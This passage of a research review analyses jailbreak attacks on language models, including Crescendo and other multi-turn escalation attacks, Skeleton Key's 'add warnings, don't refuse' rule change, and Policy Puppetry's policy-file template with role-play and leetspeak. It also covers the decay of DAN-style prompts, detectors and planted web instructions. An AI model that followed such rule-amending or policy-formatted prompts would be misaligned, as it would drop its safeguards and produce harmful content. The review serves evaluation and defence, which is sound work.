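An attacker gets more chances in a conversation than with a single prompt. Alobaid and colleagues cite an argument by Yang and colleagues that some multi-turn attacks may succeed simply through repeated sampling. On this view, the attacker keeps asking until the model happens to comply, and the gradual build-up contributes little.

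The objection is serious because repeated tries alone could produce similar success rates. With ten independent tries, a single prompt that works only 8% of the time would roughly match Crescendo's rate per run on GPT-4. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the gain to gradual steering and feedback. Five independent tries at 35% each would reach 88%. Repetition would probably do worse in practice, because some requests are harder than others and keep failing, but the two figures alone are not evidence that steering caused the gain.

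Crescendo's results allow a rough comparison with many-shot jailbreaking. One Crescendo run, with up to ten rounds, succeeded 56.2% of the time on GPT-4, while ten many-shot prompts succeeded at least once on 86% of the same requests. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 88%. An attacker limited to ten messages might therefore have done better with many-shot jailbreaking, although each many-shot prompt was very long, with about 100 examples.

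Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SEMA-Auto* that an attack with N scored turns should be compared with a single-turn attack given N attempts. They prefer to score only the last answer of each conversation, which greatly lowers the success rate of some attacks. GOAT, a ten-turn attack, succeeded on an average of 63.0% of HarmBench requests across five models when success on any turn counted, but on 17.6% when only the last turn counted. Crescendo's average fell much less, from 47.9% to 42.8%, though its rates on the newest models are far lower.

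Crescendo loses little under this rule partly because it stops as soon as its own judge accepts an answer, so the last answer is one the judge has already accepted. When Feng and colleagues ran the same judge on the same answers again, its verdict matched the first only 82.8% of the time. Some conversations had evidently ended on a lucky verdict rather than a clear success. The original Crescendo study used GPT-4 both to guide the attack and to score it, so its rates may include some of these errors, even though the researchers checked the highest-scoring answers by hand.

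Limiting the number of tries also affects Crescendo less than most other multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues first allowed each attack up to 50 exchanges with the target, then at most ten, with no restarts and up to three retries per turn. On four models, Crescendo's success rate changed by −3 to +5 percentage points. X-Teaming lost 16 to 31 points, and ActorBreaker, which can restart with a different storyline, lost 20 to 36. When three judges also had to agree on each success, Crescendo came first on three of the models and second on GPT-5, where it succeeded on 18.3% of requests. These results show that Crescendo uses a small budget well compared with other multi-turn attacks, but they don't include a comparison with the same number of single prompts.

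Retries help Crescendo with difficult requests. When Russinovich and colleagues stopped the tool from deleting refused questions, it still succeeded every time on one misinformation task but less often on the extremist manifesto. Allowing 20 rounds instead of 10 recovered only part of the lost success rate.

Other evidence shows that extra turns do more than give the attacker more attempts. In the experiment with Llama 2, the same last message had a 17.3% to 99.9% chance of success, depending on the conversation before it. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* also found that identical content could succeed or fail depending on how the attacker arranged it in the conversation. Deceptive Delight succeeded 64.6% of the time in Unit 42's tests, and repeating the plain request cannot explain that rate, since three independent tries at 5.8% would reach only about 16%. Its success rate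 also usually peaked at the third turn and fell at the fourth, whereas interchangeable attempts would have about the same chance at every turn.

Extra attempts probably account for much of the headline success rates, especially for attacks that can restart, but they don't explain why the order of the messages matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that success rates for one attempt, many attempts and many turns measure different things, and recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by limiting conversations to five turns and giving single-turn attacks roughly the same number of calls to the target. To isolate the effect of escalation, a test would also need to give both kinds of attack the same feedback, since PAIR can learn from refusals without building up a conversation.

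Some multi-turn jailbreaks also work as a single prompt. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim et al., 2025) used fixed formatting rules to convert 537 successful jailbreak conversations written by people into single prompts, keeping the user's messages and leaving out the model's replies. The prompts succeeded on 70.6% to 95.9% of the set, depending on the model, and did up to 17.5 percentage points better than the original conversations. The comparison favours the single prompts, because each was tried in three versions and scored on the most harmful answer, while each recorded conversation was replayed once and could not adapt to the new model. Crescendo conversations may also be harder to convert this way, since their messages often refer to the model's replies.

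If a multi-turn jailbreak can be compressed into a single string, a developer can block that string like any other published prompt, but the person who held the original conversation can still hold another one.

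## Behaviour-augmentation and policy-file prompts

A chatbot receives its developer's rules and its user's messages as text in the same conversation. Developers train models to give the rules more weight, but a user can still write a message that tries to amend them. Microsoft disclosed a jailbreak that does this, Skeleton Key, in June 2024. A user can also write a message that looks like a set of rules itself, as in Policy Puppetry, which the security company HiddenLayer disclosed in April 2025. Both companies reported success on models from most large developers. Unlike a Crescendo conversation, an attacker can write either attack in advance and copy it, which makes it easier to see where copying fails and the attacker has to adapt the idea.

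### Skeleton Key

In a Skeleton Key attack, as Microsoft describes it, the user asks the model to add to its rules rather than drop them: it should answer every request and put a warning in front of anything offensive, harmful or illegal instead of refusing. The user may also justify the request, for example by claiming to have safety training and to need the answers for research. If the attack works, the model confirms that it has updated its guidelines, and the user can then ask for forbidden content directly.

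In the paint shop example, a customer would ask the chatbot to keep its rule about "purple" but to say the word with a warning instead of avoiding it. The chatbot would still seem to have a rule, but the rule would no longer keep it from saying the word.

Microsoft classes the attack as forced instruction-following, which fits Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. An instruction to add warnings is harmless, and once a model has agreed to it, refusing the next request would contradict that agreement. Microsoft did not report which part of the message matters most. Comparing the attack with a plain request to ignore the rules would have shown whether offering a warning makes a difference.

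In Microsoft's tests in April and May 2024, Skeleton Key worked on seven models: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The tasks covered areas such as explosives, bioweapons, self-harm, racism and drugs, and Microsoft reports that all seven models complied fully, adding only the warning. In its one worked example, described in Redmondmag's *Microsoft Finds Multiple AI Models Susceptible to 'Skeleton Key' Attacks*, the chatbot refused a plain request about a petrol bomb, then answered it after the user asked for the change in behaviour.

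GPT-4 resisted unless the testers put the request for new behaviour in the system message. Most products built on GPT-4 don't let users write that message, though developers with direct access to the model can. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4 was distinguishing system messages from user messages. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, however, was among the seven models that complied.

Microsoft told the other affected vendors about Skeleton Key before publishing it. It also changed the software behind its Copilot assistants and used Prompt Shields, an input filter on its Azure cloud service, to detect and block the attack. It advised customers to combine an input filter, an output filter, monitoring for repeated abuse, and a system message that tells the model to resist attempts to weaken its rules. The output filter may be the most useful against reworded versions of the attack, because Skeleton Key does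 not disguise the model's answer. Microsoft gave no figures for how often any of these measures stopped the attack.

The message that changes the rules works much like a template, since the same text can precede any request. An attacker can also easily reword it by changing the reason it gives and the form of the warning. A filter would have to detect any attempt to make the model give warnings instead of refusals in order to stop much of the technique.

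### Policy Puppetry

Policy Puppetry formats a request to look like a configuration or policy file, structured text that sets what a program may do. McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) write in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* that a model that interprets such a prompt as policy may follow it instead of its system prompt or safety training. Other sections of the file can specify the answer's format or override particular instructions.

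The HiddenLayer researchers first demonstrated this on a healthcare chatbot they had built. Its system prompt required a fixed refusal to any request for medical advice, but a prompt written for that chatbot got it to provide a treatment plan. To get past safety training as well, they combined the policy layout with role-play and encodings such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. This produced a template with a slot for the forbidden request.

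They list 21 models, and the attack worked on all of them. For three, the table adds that it took "minor adjustments".

| Developer | Marked "yes" | Marked "yes", with minor adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 Preview, GPT-4.1 | o1, o3-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
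| Microsoft | Copilot | |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 72B | |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x22B | |

McCauley and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way developers train models on instructions and policies, and conclude that it is hard to patch. They published no results for prompts without the policy layout, so it is unclear how much the layout contributed. Wei and colleagues had found in 2023 that role-play and encoding could each work without such a layout.

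The table includes Copilot, which Microsoft had changed less than a year earlier to resist Skeleton Key. Those changes evidently did not stop Policy Puppetry, even though both attacks try to take over the authority to set the model's rules. HiddenLayer did not test whether the changes still stopped Skeleton Key.

### Where copying ended

HiddenLayer's disclosure makes claims about a template and about a technique, with different evidence for each. The table mainly supports the claim about the template, which worked on 18 of the 21 models without model-specific changes, a strong result for a fixed text. McCauley told TechSpective, in *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), that the team first found the prompt effective against GPT-4o and was surprised when it worked on practically all the others.

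The evidence that the technique works in other wordings is weaker. McCauley and colleagues say the prompt doesn't have to be in XML, the format of their examples, as long as the model can interpret it as policy. They also shortened it to about 200 tokens and report that it still transferred to other models fairly well. They give no figures for either change. The shortened prompt also keeps the same scene, so it is closer to a near variant than to a new use of the technique.

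The template alone was not enough for the three models that needed adjustments. McCauley and colleagues made these adjustments inside the slot, which should hold only the payload. For Gemini 2.5 and o1, they added story details to the request, and for o1 they also used a heavier encoding. In Piet and colleagues' terms, part of the exploit had moved into the payload. Someone who pasted in a plain request would probably have failed on these models, while someone who understood how the parts worked together needed only small changes. Making those changes was technique reuse rather than string reuse. HiddenLayer then published the adjusted text for Gemini 2.5 and o1, so other people could copy that too.

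This difference is between models at roughly the same point in time, so it isn't evidence that the technique kept working after a patch blocked the template. It may reflect how OpenAI and Google had trained their newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning alone doesn't explain it, since the template worked without adjustment on DeepSeek R1, which is also a reasoning model.

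The borrowed parts make it harder to decide what counts as the same technique. A policy file without role-play or encoding clearly still uses HiddenLayer's idea. A prompt that combines role-play and leetspeak without the policy layout uses only older ideas, even if most of its text comes from the published template. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a LessWrong post, similarly reports that other people had already documented every component of a prompt that worked across many models, and presents the combination as the contribution. A model patched against each component separately may still be vulnerable to the combination.

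Other people took up Policy Puppetry, though it's hard to say how often. *Deep Dive Into The Latest Jailbreak Techniques We've Seen In The Wild* (Sarig, 2025) included the technique three months after HiddenLayer disclosed it. The example in the article is a near variant of HiddenLayer's healthcare prompt, with the same layout but a different subject and spelling. Sarig, who works for the security company Pillar, gives no counts. The article also draws on published disclosures and academic work, so the example may not come from a real attack.

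### What "works on every major model" means

SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack* and TechSpective both repeated HiddenLayer's claim without testing it. Readers could easily have taken the claim to mean that the prompt nearly always worked, but a table with only "yes" entries is also consistent with a prompt that usually failed.

Suppose a company makes 100 independent attempts on each model and marks the model "yes" if at least one succeeds. A model that complies on only 5% of attempts then gets a "yes" with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If all 21 models were like this, there would be about an 88% chance of a "yes" for every model in the table. HiddenLayer does not give its number of attempts or its rule for a success. It says that encoding the request gave more consistent results for the most extreme requests and the more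 advanced models, so the template presumably failed some of the time without encoding.

A table like this can hide large differences in success rate. In a test from April 2026, Kien Do, a software developer at the security company TrendAI, tried sockpuppeting, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that the model seems to have agreed already. Do describes every model that accepted these words as at least partially vulnerable, but the success rates ranged from 15.7% of 420 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker would need about 6 attempts per success on the first model and 210 on the second, yet both would get a "yes" in HiddenLayer's table. GPT-4o-mini's rate comes from only two successes, which could both be errors by a judge that wrongly passes one failure in 200. The figure of 420 attempts is also slightly unclear, since 14 variants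 with 30 requests for each of two goals would make 840.

A claim that a jailbreak works on any harmful request needs its own count of the requests tested. HiddenLayer says that the technique can produce practically any harmful content, and prints four example requests. If these were a random sample and the only requests tested, four successes out of four would give 95% confidence only that the template works on at least 47% of such requests (0.05^¼ ≈ 0.47). HiddenLayer may well have tried many more. Microsoft lists eight areas of harm but not the number of tasks in each, and neither company reports how often the models answered the same requests without a jailbreak. Some models may have answered requests about politics, one of Microsoft's eight areas, with little or no jailbreaking.

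Microsoft also does not say how many models it tested. It lists seven on which Skeleton Key worked and names GPT-4 as resistant, but it may have tested others. Unit 42's Deceptive Delight study gives the number of attempts but does not name the models.

| Source | Attack | Models | Attempts per model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Skeleton Key | 7 affected, plus GPT-4, all named | Not given | Full compliance by the 7 |
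| McCauley and colleagues | Policy Puppetry | 21, named | Not given | Yes for all, 3 with adjustments |
| Unit 42 | Deceptive Delight | 8, unnamed | 1,000 | 65% on average |
| Do | Sockpuppeting | 7 that accepted the attack, named | 420 | 0.5% to 15.7% |

Not naming the tested models protects vendors from embarrassment and avoids giving attackers a list of targets. But nobody can then repeat the test on the same models after a patch, so the study can't help show whether a technique lasted.

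Even a model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested. Do reached GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, which accepted the attacker's opening words, whereas OpenAI's own interface rejects them. HiddenLayer's table lists Copilot, a finished product, alongside entries that are mostly models, which different services can run with different filters. A single setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a May 2026 report on 15 named commercial models, found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on.

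The results also apply only to the date of the test. Microsoft says it ran its tests in April and May 2024, while HiddenLayer gives only a publication date. A developer can change a filter the next day without renaming the model, or leave a known jailbreak working for years. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. A "yes" from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether the jailbreak works on the same company's models today.

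Most of the companies that publish these disclosures sell protection against the attacks. In its post, HiddenLayer includes a picture of its own platform detecting Policy Puppetry and concludes that language models can't truly monitor themselves for dangerous content. The table doesn't support so general a conclusion, because it covers only one family of prompts and models from one period. HiddenLayer also doesn't report how often its platform catches the attack or reworded versions of it. Microsoft's incentives are more mixed, because it sells Azure's filters but also had to admit that the attack affected models it offers to customers.

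Commercial interest gives a company reason to stop testing once it can mark a model "yes". It doesn't make the successes false, and anyone with access to the models could have checked HiddenLayer's template on the day of publication. Cisco also sells security products, yet it reports success rates for each model, ranging from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts. Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search for a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of harm costs about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A yes-or-no table would hide the differences that both reports describe between major models.

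### Why companies publish in this form

HiddenLayer and Microsoft can reasonably say that their disclosures address whether a model's refusals can be relied on, rather than exactly how often a jailbreak succeeds. A hospital deciding whether to rely on those refusals needs only one working jailbreak to know that they can fail. An attacker can also automate retries. At a 5% success rate, a jailbreak takes 20 attempts on average, which a program can easily make.

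HiddenLayer's staff also argue that waiting for a fix would leave customers unprotected. Jason Martin, its director of adversarial research, told TechSpective that the vulnerability lies deep in the training data and is harder to fix than a flaw in ordinary code. Malcolm Harkins, its chief trust and security officer, warned that healthcare chatbots could give advice they shouldn't or expose patient data. On this view, customers need to hear about the problem early so they can add monitoring outside the model, and a short table with familiar names gets their attention.

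Publication can help defenders more directly. Microsoft added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its tool for testing AI systems, so that customers could try the attack on their own applications. HiddenLayer released its full template, which gave anyone who wanted it a working attack, and its post mentions no advance notice to vendors. The release also let other researchers retest the template later, which they couldn't have done from a description alone.

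These arguments justify an early warning that businesses shouldn't rely on refusal training alone, but they don't explain why the companies left out the number of attempts and successes for each model. Those figures would have been easy to add and would hardly have helped an attacker who already had the template. A company worried that customers would read too much into the exact rates could have noted beside the figures that the rates depend on the requests and the judge.

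### Later tests

Few independent researchers have retested either attack on newer models. The most direct test of Skeleton Key is *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt*, a small pilot study by the AI safety research project Failure First. Skeleton Key prompts succeeded in one of five cases on a roughly 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and in two of five on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. With so few cases, one success in five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

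Failure First also tried 64 older jailbreak scenarios, seven of them based on Skeleton Key, on two much larger models. GPT-5.2 Codex complied with none, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with almost none. Seven failures in seven attempts rule out only a success rate above about 35%, with 95% confidence. These results may also understate the technique, because Skeleton Key is meant to run over several messages and a single message leaves out the step in which the model confirms the new rules. Failure First had not yet finished its multi-turn tests.

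The pilot's evidence about judges is stronger. A keyword-based judge classified 75% of GPT-5.2 Codex's answers as successful jailbreaks, while a language-model judge classified none of the same answers that way. Simple judges can evidently misclassify long refusals as compliance when the refusals discuss the topic. This also matters for the original disclosures, because neither Microsoft nor HiddenLayer explains how it decided that an answer was harmful.

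*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) examines how further training can remove a model's safeguards. One of its prompts, Skeleton, appears to be based on Microsoft's attack. In the study, the jailbreak prompts generally had limited effect on models without the further training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Policy Puppetry has had a larger retest. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) ran HiddenLayer's released template as a comparison for their own attacks on gpt-oss, two reasoning models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. On the smaller model, the template succeeded on 28.5% of requests in HarmBench and 1.4% to 6.3% in four other test sets. On the larger model, it succeeded on 28.9% of HarmBench requests. Chen and colleagues summarise the rates as below 10%, but the HarmBench rates are well above that. Each rate is an average across four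 judges, one of which only looks for words of refusal. The answers also scored low for harmfulness, at about 12 out of 100 on HarmBench for the smaller model, so many of the successes probably contained little harmful content.

OpenAI may have patched the template in the four months since its disclosure, but the unadjusted template may also never have worked well on OpenAI's reasoning models. HiddenLayer had needed to adjust it for both of the ones in its table, o1 and o3-mini. Chen and colleagues also had little reason to adapt the template, since they were using it as a baseline.

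The template was more effective on three other reasoning models with public weights. Its average harmfulness scores across the five test sets ranged from 16 to 24 out of 100 on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 22 to 33 on a small Qwen3 model, and 38 to 41 on a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama. These scores reflect both how often a model complied and how harmful its answers were, so they can't be compared with success rates. The released template could still get some harmful content from models outside HiddenLayer's table.

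All of this evidence concerns the template. No independent study appears to have measured newly written Policy Puppetry prompts separately on the leading models of 2026, or compared old and new wordings of either attack before and after a patch. Berenstein (2025) retested well-documented jailbreaks on models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, but does not name either attack.

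Timm and colleagues provide the closest evidence on new wordings. Their building blocks include policy impersonation and structured-data formats such as XML and JSON, but they mixed their own versions of these with other techniques, so their results don't show the effect of Policy Puppetry alone. None of their combinations reached the 75% threshold on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A policy-file prompt could still work on those models for a few requests, or only some of the time, which would have been enough for a "yes" in HiddenLayer's table.

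## What happened to jailbreak prompts shared online

HiddenLayer and Microsoft each reported on their attacks at a single point in time. Researchers collected the prompts that ordinary users posted in 2023 along with their dates, so the record of those prompts covers a longer period. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran such prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly new prompts diverged from old ones. Both studies end in December 2023 and are now dated, but they remain the most detailed public record of what happens to a jailbreak after someone posts it.

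### How users revised their prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted since December 2022 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Piet and colleagues later reused the collection and found many of the labels unreliable, partly because users had also tagged long role-play stories that suit only one request.

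Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of 803 accounts, 79% posted only one. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To see which prompts were versions of one another, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5 and sorted them into 131 groups of similar prompts. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger groups circulated for an average of 208 days and involved about 24 accounts each.

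The oldest large family consists of DAN (the role-play prompt in Alobaid and colleagues' comparison) and its close variants. It first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and reached other forums a month later. Prompts in another family were about twice as long and added techniques such as telling the model that it was running in a special developer mode. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users may have been adding text to get past new safeguards, although length had no clear relationship with success.

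Edit distance groups prompts by wording, so a newly written prompt that uses an old technique falls into a different family. Several of the large families use some form of role-play. A technique may therefore still be in use after one of its families has died out.

### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families, 55 in all, combining each with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked every question five times. They also tested 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller families. The rates below are shares of attempts.

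| GPT-3.5 version | Plain question | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts' success rates hardly changed on the June version. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from large families (71%) fell below a 10% success rate, including those that had worked best before. Three prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time, all from the other sample of 129 prompts from small families.

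By November, a user who pasted in the average jailbreak prompt got an answer a quarter as often as one who asked the question plainly. However, the averages combine very different questions. In March, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying and fewer than 1% of those about fraud, so a prompt that works 10% of the time would still raise the answer rate for fraud questions.

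The three survivors may have lasted because few people knew them, or the large families may have had no survivors by chance. Two of the three came from Discord, where Shen and colleagues saw users ask others to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection. But at a survival rate of 3 in 129, a sample of 55 would contain no survivors with probability (1 − 3/129)⁵⁵, or about 27%.

### Why the model refused to add one and one

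Shen and colleagues also put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into the disabled prompts, and the November version still refused to answer. The jailbreak text must therefore have caused the refusals. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. A filter that had learned the wording of well-known prompts would produce the same result, because it would block them whatever question they contained.

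However, a patch can target the exploit without depending on its wording. OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse any request to play a character without rules, and such a model would also refuse the sum. Claude v1.3, which resisted role-play attacks, also refused a harmless role-play request. Alternatively, OpenAI's model may have been refusing the prompt's own demands. Many of these prompts ask for unethical answers in general, and a model that rejects that instruction may never get to the arithmetic.

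It is less likely that the model became stricter overall, because it answered plain questions as often as before. Shen and colleagues do not report how many prompts or harmless questions they tried, so it is unclear how widespread the refusals were.

In their next experiment, they translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, or introduced random typos. The patch must have depended heavily on wording, because these changes left the idea intact but raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 34.4% with translation, to as much as 37.6% with paraphrasing, and to 38.8% with typos in 5% of the words. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7% with typos in 10% of its words.

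R is the average number of attempts per success after the patch divided by the number before it. From June to November, R was about 6.5 (67.1/10.3) for the unchanged prompts and about 1.7 (67.1/38.8) for prompts with 5% typos. These figures leave out the work of finding a variant that beat the original, which took seven to ten tries on average. Most single edits therefore failed, so the patch must have covered some variants as well as exact copies. The average edited prompt still did slightly worse than a plain question.

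All of these edits produced near variants. Nobody in the study wrote new prompts from the same ideas, so R for the techniques themselves remains unknown. This patch stopped most of the famous strings of 2023, but the experiment showed that misspelling them got around it more easily than one would expect if it had detected the techniques they used.

### A detector trained on last month's jailbreaks

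Piet and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on old jailbreaks recognises new ones. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model as an input classifier on the first month and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, but it still caught about 19 out of 20 although the prompts had changed.

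Each week, they then had the detector label that week's prompts as jailbreaks or benign requests and retrained it on those labels, with no human check. When allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of benign prompts, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, as many as one retrained each week on correct labels. The detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

This procedure works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. A detector would label a completely unfamiliar jailbreak benign, and the next detector, trained on that label, would let it through too, so errors would build up from week to week. They didn't, so nearly all of each week's jailbreaks must have had something in common with earlier ones. Many small changes can still add up, which is why the unchanged detector slowly got worse.

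New jailbreaks resembled the earlier ones less as time passed. In a harder version of the test, the detector started with one week of labelled data and was allowed to flag 0.3% of benign prompts. It caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining, and 95.5% with retraining every two months or no retraining.

The detector did badly when the technique changed altogether. Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks that were not in the dataset: GCG, which searches for a suffix of odd characters, and AutoDAN. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN. Their other test, which swaps in ten new payloads and checks the answers, caught 79% and 51%, because it doesn't depend on what a jailbreak looks like.

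These results complicate the claim that patches fail because they target surface forms. In 2023 people mostly edited and recirculated existing prompts, and a filter based on surface form could keep up with them as long as the edits stayed small and someone updated the filter often. Other defences that learn from examples may generalise better or worse than this filter.

The dataset probably makes the drift look slower than it was. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated daily samples, not records of use. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on prompts. They assumed that novices pick prompts with many votes and experienced users pick those gaining votes. The site supplied only 76 distinct exploits, so each appears about 40 times on average with different payloads, and the detector was often tested on text it had already been trained on.

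Some of the prompts that seemed new may also have been old. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, but Piet and colleagues dated each prompt by the day its net votes peaked, which could be much later than the day someone posted it. Most of the other 900 or so jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not independent.

Piet and colleagues also restricted the dataset to single-turn, human-written prompts that work for many payloads, which excludes multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo. They assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. Someone who notices that a prompt is failing can keep changing it until it gets through, as Shen and colleagues did with typos.

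### Staying online and still working

Shen and colleagues report that the earliest of their five most effective prompts had stayed online for more than 240 days. This is its posted lifetime, the time during which people could find and copy it, which studies of forums can easily measure. A prompt's working lifetime is the time during which it succeeds more often than the bare payload on a particular model, and measuring it requires repeated tests.

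A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, because hardly anyone has a reason to take it down, and it can also disappear while it still works. In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with over 229,000 users and one of the sources for *Do Anything Now*. The ban took down everything posted on the forum but didn't change any model. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that many of the forum's users moved to Discord.

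Instructions planted in web pages show how far the two lifetimes can diverge. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses crawled in October 2025 and found such instructions on 9,676 pages. This attack is related to jailbreaking but is not a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the page's author addresses a model that is reading on someone else's behalf and typically wants to divert it from its task rather than obtain forbidden content. Many site owners use these instructions to identify bots or to discourage them from copying personal information.

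Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the pages and found the instructions already there in 93% of copies from three months earlier, 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier. The search began with pages that still had instructions in October and missed any that had lost them before then, so these figures are not survival rates. The instructions looked less stable when the researchers checked forward in time. About 34% of those placed in ordinary page elements had gone by January 2026, although some sites may have shown automated browsers a different page. This check left out instructions in the technical headers sent with a page, which may last longer.

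Few of these instructions had any effect. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four formats. Small models with public weights followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of trials, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. An instruction can evidently stay online for a year even though current models almost always ignore it. The study didn't include older models, so it is unclear whether these instructions ever worked.

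How long a shared prompt keeps working also depends on the model. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes tests of the same 73 jailbreak prompts, taken from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and other sources, on several small models. Many runs timed out. Of those that finished, 49 of 53 succeeded on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but only 1 of 55 succeeded on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

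### Real conversations and paid services

The prompts people share on forums may differ from the ones they send to chatbots. The best public evidence of what people send is WildChat, a log of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT models. Piet and colleagues took their benign prompts from WildChat and found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts, or about 0.3%. They probably missed some, because they inspected only prompts that drew a toxic answer from another model.

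*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million conversations from WildChat and five other collections. In WildChat, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates and see little sign of an arms race.

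Their result seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' tests, in which the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March version, but the two studies measure different things. Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rates both the user's and the model's text as toxic. This measure can count an exchange of insults as a jailbreak and miss a politely worded guide to fraud. Their data also include GPT-4. A fall in toxic replies therefore doesn't show whether a particular jailbreak stopped working.

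*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a more recent version of WildChat, which runs to July 2025 and has 2.5 million conversations after cleaning. This data is harder to interpret because some of its patterns come from programs that send many identical templates for tasks such as translation. Anyone counting repeated strings would have to separate this traffic from people copying jailbreaks. No public study appears to have tracked individual jailbreak prompts through the newer data.

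Some jailbreaks now reach users without anyone posting the text. Shen and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that people were packaging prompts and models together as a service. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino) reported on a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models. A month later, *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) described Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that resells jailbroken access to Grok, according to the security company ThreatDown. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that another subscription service, Luciferus, is on sale on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

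A seller who relies on a jailbreak has reason to keep it secret, since customers could otherwise use it for free and the model's developer could patch it sooner. Every customer request reuses the string, but the customers never see it. A study that collects prompts from forums would miss it, though the developer may still find it in its own logs.

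## The same attacks retested on updated models

The shared prompts of 2023 were fixed texts, and they mostly stopped working when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5. Many published attacks are instead methods that generate a new prompt for each request. Retesting these methods on newer models comes closer to measuring how long a technique lasts, although most of them also contain some fixed text.

### Two early comparisons

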